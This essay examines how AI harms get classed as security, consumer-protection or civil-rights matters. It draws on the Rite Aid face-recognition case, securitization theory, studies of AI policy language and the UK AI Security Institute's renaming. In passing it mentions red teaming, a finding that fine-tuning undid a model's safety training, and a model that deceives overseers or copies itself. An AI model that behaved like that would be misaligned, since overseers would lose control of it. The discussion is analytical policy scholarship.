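# What gets counted as a security risk in AI, and why it matters

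## Securitization theory and three ways to classify an AI harm

In the study of international relations, securitization is the process by which an issue becomes a security matter that justifies measures outside normal politics. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the theory its best-known form in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). Scholars have since used it to study migration, terrorism, climate change and computer networks, and some now apply it to the language of AI policy.

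Governments can classify harms from artificial intelligence as matters of consumer protection, civil rights or security. Consumer protection law covers unfair or deceptive commercial practices and unsafe products. Civil rights law, which Europeans call fundamental rights law, protects people against discrimination, among other things. The choice of category affects which officials take charge, what they may spend, how much the public learns and whose agreement they need. A case about shoplifting in American drugstores is a good first example because its facts would fit any of the three categories with little change.

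### One false match, handled three ways

From 2012 to 2020, the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot people it suspected of theft. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. Rite Aid said it disagreed with the allegations but was glad to settle, according to WHYY's *Rite Aid banned from facial recognition tech use for 5 years*. Because of the settlement, no court tried the facts, and the account below is the FTC's.

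Store security staff built a database of at least tens of thousands of "persons of interest" from security camera stills, phone snapshots and sometimes photographs of driving licences. Cameras then captured the face of everyone who walked in. Software compared each face with the database and gave each comparison a confidence score. If the score was above a set threshold, the software sent an alert to employees' phones with both pictures and an instruction. The most common instruction, "Approach and Identify", meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. The alerts generally left out the confidence score, so employees could not tell how strong a match was.

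The FTC's (2023) complaint against Rite Aid describes a single entry in the company's facial recognition database that set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 stores across the country. Staff in the Bronx uploaded another picture in May 2020, and by July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99 percent of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. They also called the police on a Black woman whose face the software had matched to a picture that staff described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Rite Aid had not asked either of its two vendors how accurate the software was, and the first vendor's contract disclaimed any warranty of accuracy. The only risk listed in an internal presentation in favour of expanding the programme was how the media and customers would react.

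The FTC treated this as an unfair commercial practice. To win on that ground, it had to show that the practice caused or was likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers could not reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh it. The agency did not have to prove that anyone at Rite Aid meant harm or that race played a part, so injury to a white man wrongly flagged as a thief would count as much as injury to anyone else.

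An injured shopper cannot bring the case himself, though, because only the Commission can enforce that part of the FTC Act. He can only complain and hope the agency acts. The remedy also aims more at preventing future harm than at compensating for past harm. Under the announced settlement, Rite Aid may not use face recognition for surveillance for five years, and it must delete the images and any algorithms built from them. If it later uses a similar system, it must post clear notices, tell people when it enrolls them or acts against them, and answer their complaints in writing. The announced terms include no payment to the shoppers. The Supreme Court had held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the provision under which the agency seeks court injunctions does not let it recover money for consumers. The girl's family could still sue Rite Aid for wrongful detention under state law,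 at their own expense.

The same facts also describe discrimination. *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023), from the privacy group EPIC, uses the label in its headline. About 80 percent of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60 percent of the stores with face recognition were in areas where they were not. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in mainly Black or Asian areas, or when the database entry had a typically feminine name. These disparities were an aggravating factor in the FTC's case, but they would be the central issue in a civil rights case.

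The injured person can bring a civil rights claim herself, demand the company's records as evidence and ask for damages. But her injury has to fit the statute, which is hard in the United States. The federal ban on discrimination in public accommodations covers hotels, restaurants and places of entertainment but leaves out most ordinary shops. An 1866 statute gives everyone the same right to make contracts as white citizens, which would cover buying medicine. To use it, she must prove intentional discrimination and, since *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020), that she would not have suffered the loss but for her race. A company that never checked whether its software worked worse on Black faces was careless, which is not enough to prove intent. The statute also does not cover sex discrimination. Her claim would be easier under the EU's Race Equality Directive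 of 2000, which covers goods and services and includes neutral-looking practices that put an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage. Once she shows facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the company must disprove it. Under either system, the white man with the same false match would usually have no case.

Now suppose the camera hangs over a US passport desk, and the database is a government watchlist. Border officers may carry out routine searches without a warrant or any particular suspicion. The traveller can file an inquiry with the Department of Homeland Security's redress programme, but the answer usually won't tell her whether she was on a list. The main exceptions are for US citizens and residents whom an airline has turned away because of the no-fly list. If she sues, she has to prove an error while the government holds all the evidence and can resist disclosing it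 on law enforcement grounds or, in the extreme case, by claiming state secrets. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let a man sue a Border Patrol agent for damages under the Constitution, partly because it thought such questions of national security belonged to Congress. A claim against the government itself is still possible, with wide exceptions.

The secrecy has a serious purpose, because a straight answer would tell someone who belongs on the watchlist that officials suspect him. A shop could argue the same about thieves, but the FTC evidently gave that argument little weight, since its order requires the notices. So even if the software, the blurry photograph and the humiliation were identical in all three settings, what the person affected had to prove and her chances of finding out what had happened would be quite different.

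### How an issue becomes a security issue

Until late in the twentieth century, most specialists used "security" to mean a state's ability to defend itself by military means. In the 1990s, a younger generation wanted to extend the term to poverty, human rights and the environment. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) recounts that Buzan, Wæver and their colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, known as the "Copenhagen School", worried that calling these issues security problems would lead to the state handling them as emergencies. They kept survival as the core of the concept, but studied how people come to agree that something is a threat rather than listing threats themselves.

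Securitization theory distinguishes five elements. In an invented example, a minister tells parliament that a hostile state is about to use an AI model to shut down the country's hospitals, and asks for the power to seize computing centres without a court order. The minister is the securitizing actor, usually someone with enough authority for the claim to carry weight. The hospital system, or the nation that depends on it, is the referent object, the thing said to need protection and to have a legitimate claim to survive. The attack is the claimed threat, and parliament is the audience. Seizing computing centres without a court order is the extraordinary measure, because ordinary procedures would not allow it.

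Buzan and his co-authors distinguished military, political, economic, societal and environmental sectors, and the referent object changes with the sector. It may be a state, but it may also be a currency, a religious community or a local species. For AI, the widest candidate is humanity as a whole. A speaker may instead mean a country or its technological lead, and the difference matters because measures that protect one may do little for the others.

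Securitization theory borrows the idea of a speech act from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A speech act is an utterance that does something as well as describing something, as saying "I do" at a wedding marries you. Declaring a matter one of security is likewise supposed to move it out of public policy, where people argue under known rules, and into an area where they may set those rules aside.

But securitization happens only when the relevant audience accepts the claim. If parliament tells the minister to come back with evidence and a proper bill, the minister has only made a securitizing move. The distinction matters for AI because officials, company heads and researchers announce mortal dangers every week, and counting their announcements measures only securitizing moves.

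The weakest part of securitization theory, as its own adherents admit, is how to tell when an audience has accepted a security claim. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, quotes Wæver conceding that "audience" needs a better definition. One proposal treats a change in policy as the sign of acceptance, but policies change by degrees. Another separates popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. The most useful refinement comes from Paul Roe, who distinguished moral support from formal support. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win over the British public but won the vote in parliament, which was enough to go to war. In AI policy, the audience with the power to approve may be smaller still, perhaps a budget committee or a few agency heads, and the public may hear of the matter afterwards or not at all.

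The review also finds that scholars have mostly studied securitizations that succeeded. This biases the research, because choosing cases where the alarm worked makes alarm seem to work every time. Scholars need to study failures and partial successes to show what the theory can explain.

A securitized danger may still be real. Critical Legal Thinking gives the standard comparison between road deaths and terrorism. Traffic kills far more people every year, yet states leave it to ordinary law, while they have used terrorism since 2001 to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. Both dangers exist, but their political treatment differs. People can also accept a threat that doesn't exist, as they did with Iraq's supposed stockpile of weapons in 2003. The opposite surely happens too, when no one with the standing to declare a grave danger does so. Someone can believe that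 an AI model could help a terrorist make a pathogen and also say that officials have securitized biological risk from AI, because the second statement is about how people have handled the risk, not how large it is.

The word "securitization" carries a disapproving tone because the Copenhagen School generally preferred normal politics, with its debate and its courts. The school also had in mind the security dilemma, in which one state arms for defence, its neighbours cannot be sure of that and arm as well, and everyone ends up less safe. Some critics reply that normal politics can be the problem. As Critical Legal Thinking notes, they hold that climate change is so dangerous that it ought to be securitized to mobilise resources. Anatol Lieven argued in *Climate Change and the Nation State* (2020) that the label would also bring in military officers, experts whom conservatives listen to. Daniel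 Deudney had warned against this in 1990, arguing that national security language stirs up nationalism, which is a poor basis for solving a problem that requires states to work together.

Both arguments apply fairly directly to AI. If a model can find flaws in a power grid faster than engineers can repair them, a two-year public consultation seems too slow, and publishing the details would help attackers. Treating the problem as a security issue can bring faster action, money and a lawful way to keep dangerous details secret. Whether a particular case needs these measures, and whether they stay limited to it, has to be judged on the evidence in that case.

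### Routine, risk and the way back

Much of what governments do about security involves no speech like the invented minister's. A group of scholars known loosely as the Paris School, with Didier Bigo and Jef Huysmans among its central figures, studies daily practice instead, including databases, forms, risk scores and the habits of the people who run them. Bigo writes of "insecurity professionals", such as police, border guards and intelligence officers. When the same professionals handle migration, asylum, terrorism and drug trafficking, these come to look like parts of a single problem, and people lose sight of other ways to understand them, for instance as questions of inequality. These professionals also gain authority from the belief that they know more about the danger than outsiders do.

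The tools matter in their own right. *'Securitization' revisited* reports Thierry Balzacq's finding that the EU's systems for exchanging information helped create a field of insecurity, and that links between databases turned some officials into security professionals. Huysmans adds that technical systems often come first and shape the political argument that follows. Tugba Basaran found the same in law. Waiting zones inside airports, where travellers have fewer rights than they would a few metres further on, often rest on quite ordinary legislation rather than an emergency decree.

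Rite Aid's programme seems to fit Bigo's account on a small scale, although a pharmacy chain is very different from the border police he studied. Nobody at the company declared that its survival was at stake. It acted through routine, using a watchlist, phone alerts and a training instruction to "push for as many enrollments as possible". Even when an alert instructed employees only to observe the customer or offer service, they more often recorded asking the person to leave.

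The Paris view covers cases that a search for dramatic speeches would miss, and it avoids the difficulty of measuring an audience's consent. But if ordinary laws and databases can securitize, exceptional measures no longer mark the boundary, and a determined analyst can find securitization in any office that keeps records. It is safer to keep the strict definition, which requires measures outside normal politics, and to treat routine practice as a separate kind of evidence. A new testing contract or a move from one department to another may make exceptional powers easier to introduce without itself being an exceptional measure.

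A further complication is that much AI policy is framed in terms of risk, with no identified enemy. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) disagrees with scholars who had concluded that risk is simply the new security, a way to make exceptional measures permanent and aim them at dangers that are merely possible. He distinguishes threats, which directly cause harm, from risks, which are the conditions that make harm possible. Politicians who speak of threats identify something to defend against and ask for exceptional means, while those who speak of risks ask for long-term precaution. Corry calls the second approach "riskification" and argues that it has its own advantages and dangers.

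Officials can treat a model that can write malicious code as a threat or as a risk. An official who sees a threat asks which foreign group will use the model and how to stop them, perhaps with sanctions or a ban. An official who sees a risk asks what would let anyone misuse it, and proposes safeguards on the model, reporting duties for the developer and repairs to old hospital software. The response to a threat requires a culprit and ends, at least in principle, when that culprit is beaten. Precautions against a risk may never end, because there is no culprit to beat and it is hard to declare a precaution complete when the harm has not yet happened.

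In practice the two logics mix. *Politics for the day after tomorrow*, an article on climate policy, notes that climate debate is full of talk of crisis and apocalypse, yet rarely leads to extraordinary measures and mostly yields piecemeal, technical risk management. The article treats this as a single politics that joins both logics. People who study AI should therefore read budgets and statutes as well as speeches, because apocalyptic words may go with very mild measures.

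Desecuritization occurs when an issue leaves the security category and returns to ordinary politics, law or administration. The parties can settle the conflict or come to describe it in other terms, or a newer danger can take its place. People can also stop discussing the issue, which is a reason to be cautious about treating desecuritization as good in itself. A traveller harmed by a flawed border algorithm gains if the government stops calling it a security matter and hands it to a court. But if the government keeps using the algorithm and just stops talking about it, she loses the public debate in which she could have challenged it.

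### Those who cannot speak, and two meanings of "security"

Lene Hansen made the best-known objection to the Copenhagen account in *The Little Mermaid's Silent Security Dilemma* (2000). She pointed out that a theory built on speech will overlook people who cannot safely speak. One of her examples was honour killing. A woman whose relatives may kill her is in grave danger, but saying so in public may provoke them to do it. She therefore makes no securitizing move, and a researcher who looks only for such moves will miss the danger.

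Hansen's objection applies well to AI. A migrant without papers whom a face recognition system misidentifies has good reason not to complain, because complaining would lead officials to her. Rite Aid's customers were in a milder form of the same position. The company had told employees not to reveal its system to customers or the media, and customers who didn't know about the system could not complain about it. Those who did find out wrote to the company about humiliation and racial profiling, but none of them had the standing to declare a danger and be believed. This is the other half of Hansen's point: because the theory starts from powerful speakers, scholars who use it tend to record what those speakers fear.

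The turn to practices partly answers Hansen's objection, because a researcher can examine the database, the error rates and the detention records without waiting for the victim to speak. Hansen herself went on to study images as well as words, and the review describes her work as lying between the schools. A reply to a different criticism also helps. In 2019 Alison Howell and Melanie Richter-Montpetit accused the theory of having racist foundations. Wæver and Buzan (2020) rejected the charge in *Racism, Reading and Responsibility*, alleging, among other things, that the critics had made citation errors and confused what the theory does not do with what it cannot do. That distinction would partly answer Hansen too, since nothing in the theory forbids asking who was unable to speak. But a researcher has to remember to ask, because none of the five elements prompts the question.

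In *Where Computer Security Meets National Security* (2005), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum raised a different difficulty, that "security" is used for two separate ideas. Technical computer security, which comes from computer science and engineering, protects machines and their users against attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data. Its moral basis is the interest of the people who rely on the machines. National cyber security comes from governments' worries about attacks on critical infrastructure, about the networks themselves and about dangerous groups that organise online. Its moral basis is collective safety, and Nissenbaum used the Copenhagen theory to show how it comes to be treated as urgent.

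Protecting users and protecting the nation can require different things. An engineer who cares about users will want encryption that nobody can break, while an intelligence agency that cares about the nation may want to read the messages. The two goals often coincide. A hospital that repairs its servers, for example, protects both its patients and the country's infrastructure. The contrast therefore does not show that national cyber security is a pretext, only that an argument for one goal is not automatically an argument for the other. With AI, the two are very easy to confuse, because "AI security" may mean stopping thieves from copying a model, stopping users from tricking it into breaking its rules, or keeping a rival state behind. An engineer may badly need the first two without having any view on the third.

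Hansen and Nissenbaum later described "technification" in *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (2009). The term means presenting an issue as one that only technical experts can judge and that is therefore politically neutral. Expert judgement is often indispensable in computing, more so than in most fields. The problem arises when people who defer to experts on how an attack works also defer to them, without noticing, on how much surveillance to accept in return.

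### Tests, and the questions for every case

Most expert authority over AI now comes from tests, including evaluations and red teaming. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail or cause harm. The name comes from military exercises in which a red team plays the enemy.

The Rite Aid case shows why both plain evaluation and red teaming are needed. A plain evaluation would have run the software on a large set of photographs of known people and counted the false matches, overall and by race and sex. This would have caught most of what went wrong without anyone having to imagine an attacker. A red team might have tried to get an innocent person onto the watchlist with a blurred snapshot, or to get a known thief past the camera in a hat and glasses. Testers who imagine an attacker will find the weaknesses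 an attacker would use, but they may miss failures that harm ordinary people when nobody is attacking the system. So what testers look for depends partly on whether the people who ordered the test had security, discrimination or faulty products in mind.

To compare cases across countries and agencies, it helps to put the same four questions to each.

1. Who called the matter one of security, and in what words?
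2. What money and what powers moved as a result?
3. What became secret?
4. Who accepted the classification, and who contested it?

In the Rite Aid case, the company used the language of security, referring to persons of interest and a "911 Alert", while the FTC wrote about consumers and injury. The FTC used its existing power under a general commerce statute, so the case restricted Rite Aid's use of the technology without creating new authority. The case also moved from secrecy to disclosure, the reverse of most security cases. The programme had been hidden, but the FTC's complaint was public and the order requires notices.

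Acceptance came in formal steps, starting with the commissioners' 3–0 vote to sue and settle. FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation* records that a federal judge entered the agreed order on 26 February 2024. On 5 March, the Commission revised an older data security order against the company to match. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but consented to the terms, and the shoppers were not parties to the case.

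## What studies of AI policy language have found

Researchers have studied who calls AI a security matter, and in what words, by counting what appears in large numbers of policy texts. They have done this for the United States, the European Union and China, sometimes by hand and sometimes with software. Some also draw conclusions about which policies work, which is much harder to learn from a text.

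### Two ways of talking in Washington

In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied twenty-five American "speech acts", including federal reports and orders, statements by scientists and think tanks, and articles from CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with codes such as "risk" or "adversary". They took their first codes from securitization theory, added more after a first reading and ended with thirty.

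They printed totals for nine of the codes. Security came first with 1,367, followed by risk (1,135), control (659), militarization (575), regulation (457), protection (388), threat (383), impact (293) and adversary (255). They also counted how often two codes occurred together. Part of that table reads:

| Code | With risk | With threat | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 145 | 90 | 25 |
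| Control | 106 | 14 | 13 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 1 |
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 18 |

Risk is three times as common as threat in these texts, so it would appear more often beside most other codes even if the pairings meant nothing. Dividing by each code's total roughly corrects for this. Security appears with a little under a quarter of the threat codings and an eighth of the risk codings. Regulation appears with about 6 percent of the risk codings and 2 percent of the threat codings, and almost never with an adversary. So the texts do seem to link threat more with security and risk more with regulation. But militarization appears with risk and threat at nearly the same rate, between 2 and 3 percent, so an author who writes "risk" does not necessarily mean something mild.

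Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that US government texts use two "grammars", one of threat and one of risk, and that the choice varies with the issuing body. In the 2023 executive order on AI, regulation accounted for 20.32 percent of the codes applied to the text and militarization for 1.60 percent. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, regulation accounted for 3.34 percent and militarization for 10.67 percent, and the researchers counted 696 references to China. Two texts fitted neither grammar, including a 2024 State Department statement that didn't name an enemy, a danger or anything in need of protection.

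A commission on national security can be expected to write about national security. The researchers date its report to 2019, under President Trump, while the order came from President Biden, so the two documents differ in the kind of body that issued them, the year and the president. The researchers raise the political explanation but leave it open because they have too few texts.

Another problem is that a text can evidently score as highly militarized because of its subject, without asking anyone for exceptional powers. The highest militarization share they give, 43.7 percent, belongs to *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, a paper by the Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress and by policy makes no recommendations.

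### When the thing to protect is humanity

Most of the scientific texts had a wider referent object, presenting AI as a danger to humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells identified this as "macrosecuritization", a term Buzan and Wæver introduced in 2009 for a danger so broad that it covers many smaller security issues, as the Cold War did. Three of these texts came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, and called for international governance of catastrophic risks. Another was the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

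Some experts wrote about threats to the nation instead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, argued in a 2024 essay that rivals such as China endangered the United States and the "free world".

The researchers class the Center's sentence as threat-based because it mentions extinction and compares AI with nuclear war. But it uses the words "risk" and "risks", not "threat", and it names no adversary and proposes no particular measure. A program that counted words would have grouped it with the risk texts. Either choice is defensible, so the classification depends a good deal on the coder's judgement. The article doesn't report any check on whether a second coder would have agreed.

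Efforts to protect a nation can interfere with protecting humanity. Nathan Sears argued in a 2023 dissertation that past attempts to treat dangers to humanity as a common security problem have failed mainly because of rivalry between great powers. A government that fears losing an AI race may spend more and take less care, and in an extreme case it might attack a rival's data centres.

National security measures can also help everyone. If the US government makes companies protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from Chinese theft, the weights will also be harder for terrorists to steal. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compare this with biological weapons, which states first gave up for national security reasons and later banned by treaty.

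### Does the count favour risk management?

The two researchers, who work at an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, conclude that managing risks leads to more lasting and cooperative policy than naming threats. Their counts can't test this conclusion, because the codes record what a text is about, not whether the policy lasted, prevented harm or won foreign cooperation. They base the conclusion on theory, including Corry's, and on hypothetical cases like the stolen weights.

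The argument is still reasonable, and they are fair about its weak points. They acknowledge that constant talk of risk can make insecurity feel permanent and lead people to police themselves. They also observe that a duty to report a model's test results to the government needs no security label, since drug and aircraft makers have similar duties, and this holds regardless of the counts.

Their main example of a risk-based text fits their claim poorly, though. The 2023 order lasted less than fifteen months before the next president rescinded it. This proves little, because a new president can cancel any executive order. Testing the claim would require following many policies of both kinds to see what happened to them.

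### A larger corpus

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, used software to study many more texts. They first chose 91 "model policies" with advice from experts and sorted them into five groups: industrial policy (28), safety and security (20), national security (19), civil and human rights (14) and antitrust (10). Nearly all were American. Civil and human rights made up 15 percent of the collection, but the team picked the texts by hand, so this share doesn't show how common such policies are. The team treated consumer protection as one of six parts of civil and human rights, with a fifth of that category's weight.

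The software searched for words common in one group and rare in the others, and divided each group's language into ten topics. It also cut the policies into 1,854 overlapping passages and compared their meaning with written definitions of 31 policy aims, such as export controls or consumer protection. Each policy's score for an aim came from the passage closest in meaning to that aim's definition.

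The words "individual", "consumer" and "employment" distinguish civil rights texts, while "country", "export" and "control" distinguish national security texts. Risk management and governance frameworks had the largest average topic share in the civil rights group, at 14 percent, compared with 11 percent for the core language of rights and discrimination and 10 percent for consumer protection, so civil rights policy also uses the vocabulary of risk. In the national security group, defence and security law had the largest share, at 19 percent.

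The results of the comparison of meanings were much less clear-cut. On average, the safety policies scored slightly higher for national security (54.7) than for safety (53.3). Carvão's team regard such overlap as their core finding, because laws have several aims at once and cybersecurity matters to both soldiers and ordinary users.

That is partly true, but some of the overlap probably comes from the scoring method. Colorado's AI Act, which deals with discrimination in decisions such as hiring, scored 56.69 for national security, almost the same as the 56.56 for the AI Diffusion Framework, a federal rule on exporting advanced chips and models. When the team used six commercial language models to rate the Colorado law, its national security scores were between 0 and 9, which seems more accurate. At least nine of the twenty safety policies, including the EU AI Act and a bill to protect whistleblowers,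 also had identical shares for all ten topics. The team warns that its method can push scores towards the middle.

They then tried it on 883 American public documents from AGORA, a database at Georgetown University. Their own model and two commercial ones produced broadly similar totals for civil rights, antitrust and industrial policy. The models differed mainly in whether they classified a document as safety or national security, so any shift measured between those two categories will probably depend partly on the model used. The scores also don't reflect what a passage does, so a clause exempting military systems from a law could raise the law's national security score, just as a clause funding them would.

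### Europe, China and the word "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms occur close together in EU, US and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. The terms closest to "safety" were health and security in the EU texts, robustness and reliability in the US texts, and stability and testing in the Chinese texts. They conclude that the three governments share a vocabulary but regulate different things, with the EU certifying a product, the United States trying to improve a system, and China managing part of its social order.

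The differences are suggestive, but the predictions were only fairly accurate. Guo and Zhang expected fundamental rights to appear close to safety in the EU texts, and harm and bias to do so in the American ones, but none of these terms reached the top five. The Chinese result needs particular care. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains that the word *anquan* covers both safety and security. An official who uses it may not have chosen between the two meanings, so researchers cannot treat its count as a count of either English word.

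Other work on the EU relies more on close reading and argument. In *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023), Daniel Mügge argued that digital rules with mainly commercial aims were acquiring a security purpose. Discussing the AI rules, then still in preparation, he considered it undecided whether military uses should dominate regulation and whether the alliance with the United States should outweigh Europe's own approach. In *Fortifying digital Europe*, Lingevičius uses the concept of riskification to examine a related inconsistency, in which the EU presents AI as mainly technical and commercial while dwelling on its risks.

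Chander and Gürses (2024) are more critical, arguing in *From Infrastructural Power to Redistribution* that the EU's digital agenda already strengthens securitization through military and law enforcement projects. This need not contradict Mügge, since he was writing about regulation and they are writing about what the EU builds. These collections contain hardly any British texts. The one UK law that Carvão's team included concerns competition and consumers.

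### Borrowed words and company tests

Companies also shape what officials mean by safety. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that developers' testing routines are part of securitization. In a common method, people rank a chatbot's possible answers, and a second model learns to predict their preferences and rewards the chatbot for answers they would prefer. Red teams then search for prompts that still produce harmful answers, and the developer retrains the chatbot on what they find.

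This cycle improves a product but cannot guarantee safety. The raters may represent some social groups better than others, and no team can try every prompt. Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment in which fewer than a hundred training examples undid a model's safety training. Following Bigo, they see the cycle as a way to manage public unease. They conclude that it persuaded the US government to accept such training and red teaming as sufficient, as shown by the 2023 order's use of red teaming.

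That last step is weak, although a test does fall short of a guarantee. Officials may have turned to red teaming because it was the best test available, and they can ask for test results without declaring them sufficient. "Securitization" also fits poorly under the strict definition, because the companies said they had the danger under control, which is closer to reassurance than to a demand for exceptional measures.

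In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object to how AI developers have used engineering terms. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use and environment. Someone must first decide how much risk is acceptable, preferably through democratic debate. On one formal scale, a system at the top level may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

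Khlaaf and Myers West, both of the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies have kept established safety and security terms but dropped the discipline behind them, a practice they call "safety revisionism". For example, engineers use a safety case to demonstrate that they have met a target, but Google DeepMind's safety framework uses one to help set the target. Similarly, "red teaming" in AI has come to mean probing a model for harmful outputs, whereas a red team in cybersecurity stages a realistic attack to see whether an organisation detects it and responds.

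They worry most about military use. Officers who recognise the terms may approve a system that never met the usual standard, and talk of an arms race with China makes the lower standard easier to defend. If they are right, a security label can loosen control over a technology as well as tighten it. They too appeal to national security in opposing the lower standard, because unreliable systems would endanger the forces that depend on them.

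Most of Khlaaf and Myers West's evidence comes from comparing definitions, and they do not identify a military system that was approved because someone misunderstood a term. Tests of a model's capabilities also examine what a malicious person could do with a model that works perfectly, which a study of faults can miss. Khlaaf and Myers West accept that such tests can be useful, but not as a substitute for safety engineering.

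*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) instead proposes keeping the two terms separate and reserving "security" mainly for defence against malicious actors. That would make policy texts easier to compare, but it would not settle whether safety or security should take priority. Khlaaf and Myers West warn against putting security ahead of safety, because an enemy who tampers with a targeting system can also cause it to hit the wrong people.

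### From a label to its effect

A text can show that an official used a security label, but not that the label changed funding or made anything secret. In the four cases of *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026), which include the EU Chips Act, security language went further than legal change, while tight budgets and divided member states limited what the EU could do. With military AI, policy went further than the security language. Lingevičius points out in *Tracing Military AI in the EU* that the EU left military uses out of the AI Act, yet its defence programmes already involve technologies with both civilian and military uses, under the name of industrial policy. Counting security terms would therefore overstate the effect of security language on chip policy and miss much of what happened in defence.

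Official strategies are especially poor evidence of spending. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026), which covers thirteen African countries and the African Union, treats them as a record of how governments present AI, because they often set goals beyond what governments can soon achieve. Secrecy is even harder to study, because researchers may be unable to read the most relevant documents. One anonymous security expert urged Carvão and colleagues to drop the national security category, partly because its secrecy makes it a poor fit for a tool that depends on transparency.

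Timing can help show whether calling AI a security matter affects spending. The label may have contributed to an increase in a testing budget if ministers started using it first, but it did not cause an increase that came earlier. *Post-GPT Policy*, by Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, studies EU texts and media around two developments, the spread of ChatGPT-style systems and the introduction of the AI Act. But one event can change both language and budgets. After a serious cyberattack, officials would probably talk more about security and spend more on it even if the talk had no influence on the spending. Changes in company language can be hard to explain for the same reason. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) finds that mentions of "safety" on OpenAI's website rose fivefold in 2023–2024, when the company's products, critics and regulators were all changing.

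Comparing two programmes helps show whether relabelling one changed how it was run. Ideally, the programmes would be similar and face the same events, and officials would relabel only one of them. If both stopped publishing their test results in the same year, the label would probably not be the reason.

Officials sometimes also state their reasons. A budget request that cites a foreign threat to justify new money, or a decision to withhold a file under a national security exemption, links the label to its effect far more directly than a count can. The stated reason may be a pretext, and an agency that cites security might have withheld the file anyway on other grounds. Even so, the ground it chose would determine which legal rules the requester had to overcome.

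## The UK institute that changed its name from Safety to Security

In November 2023 the British government set up the AI Safety Institute, a research body inside its science ministry that tests the most advanced AI models. On 14 February 2025 the minister responsible, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, four months before the US Commerce Department's testing centre also dropped "Safety" from its name. Both British names shorten to AISI. The institute published plans and results under both names, so its documents show fairly well what else changed.

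### The promises of 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the institute in a speech to the Royal Society in October 2023. UKAuthority quotes him promising that it would explore "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* repeated the promise and described the extreme case as humanity losing control of AI.

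*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out four priorities for early tests. The first, "dual-use capabilities", was to measure how much a model could help someone commit cybercrime, run a disinformation campaign or make a chemical or biological weapon. The second, "societal impacts", covered psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination. The third was to find out how easily people could break a model's safeguards or steal its weights. The fourth was loss of control, for instance through a model that deceives its overseers or copies itself.

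National security was part of the plan from the beginning. The ministry argued that some of the tests required such sensitive knowledge that only governments could run them, and it intended to draw on defence and intelligence experts.

The paper also defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and whether they affected one person or the whole world. It defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them, which is close to what Nissenbaum called technical computer security. Under these definitions, a recruitment model that marks down women is a safety problem, and so is a chatbot that explains how to make nerve gas, since nobody has attacked the chatbot. When Kyle put "Security" in the institute's name, he meant something different and wider, the security of the country and protection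 from crime.

### What Kyle called security

Kyle announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. In his speech, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and presented managing risk as a condition for economic growth. In the accompanying release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the UK government listed the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and said the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

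These four subjects differ greatly in scale. A biological weapon could kill millions, while most frauds cost one person some money, and governments have long dealt with dishonest selling under consumer protection law. But all four involve somebody who deliberately misuses a model. Bias usually involves no such person, since a bank's software can turn down thousands of Black applicants for loans even though nobody at the bank or the developer wanted that result. The list therefore reflects threat-based thinking more than the size of the harm.

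The exclusion of freedom of speech is odder, because the founding paper had not made it a testing priority. The phrase may have referred to work on misinformation, which some politicians regard as policing opinion. The release doesn't mention misinformation or privacy, two of the social harms covered by the promises made in 2023, so it was unclear whether the institute would still work on them.

Kyle (2025) gave his reasons ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the AI abilities most relevant to national security had clearly grown over the previous 18 months, and that the new name matched what the public would expect of such a body. He assigned work on bias to his own department, through a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance, which means checking whether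 AI systems work as their makers claim. He also told the institute to test models from any country, open or closed, and warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

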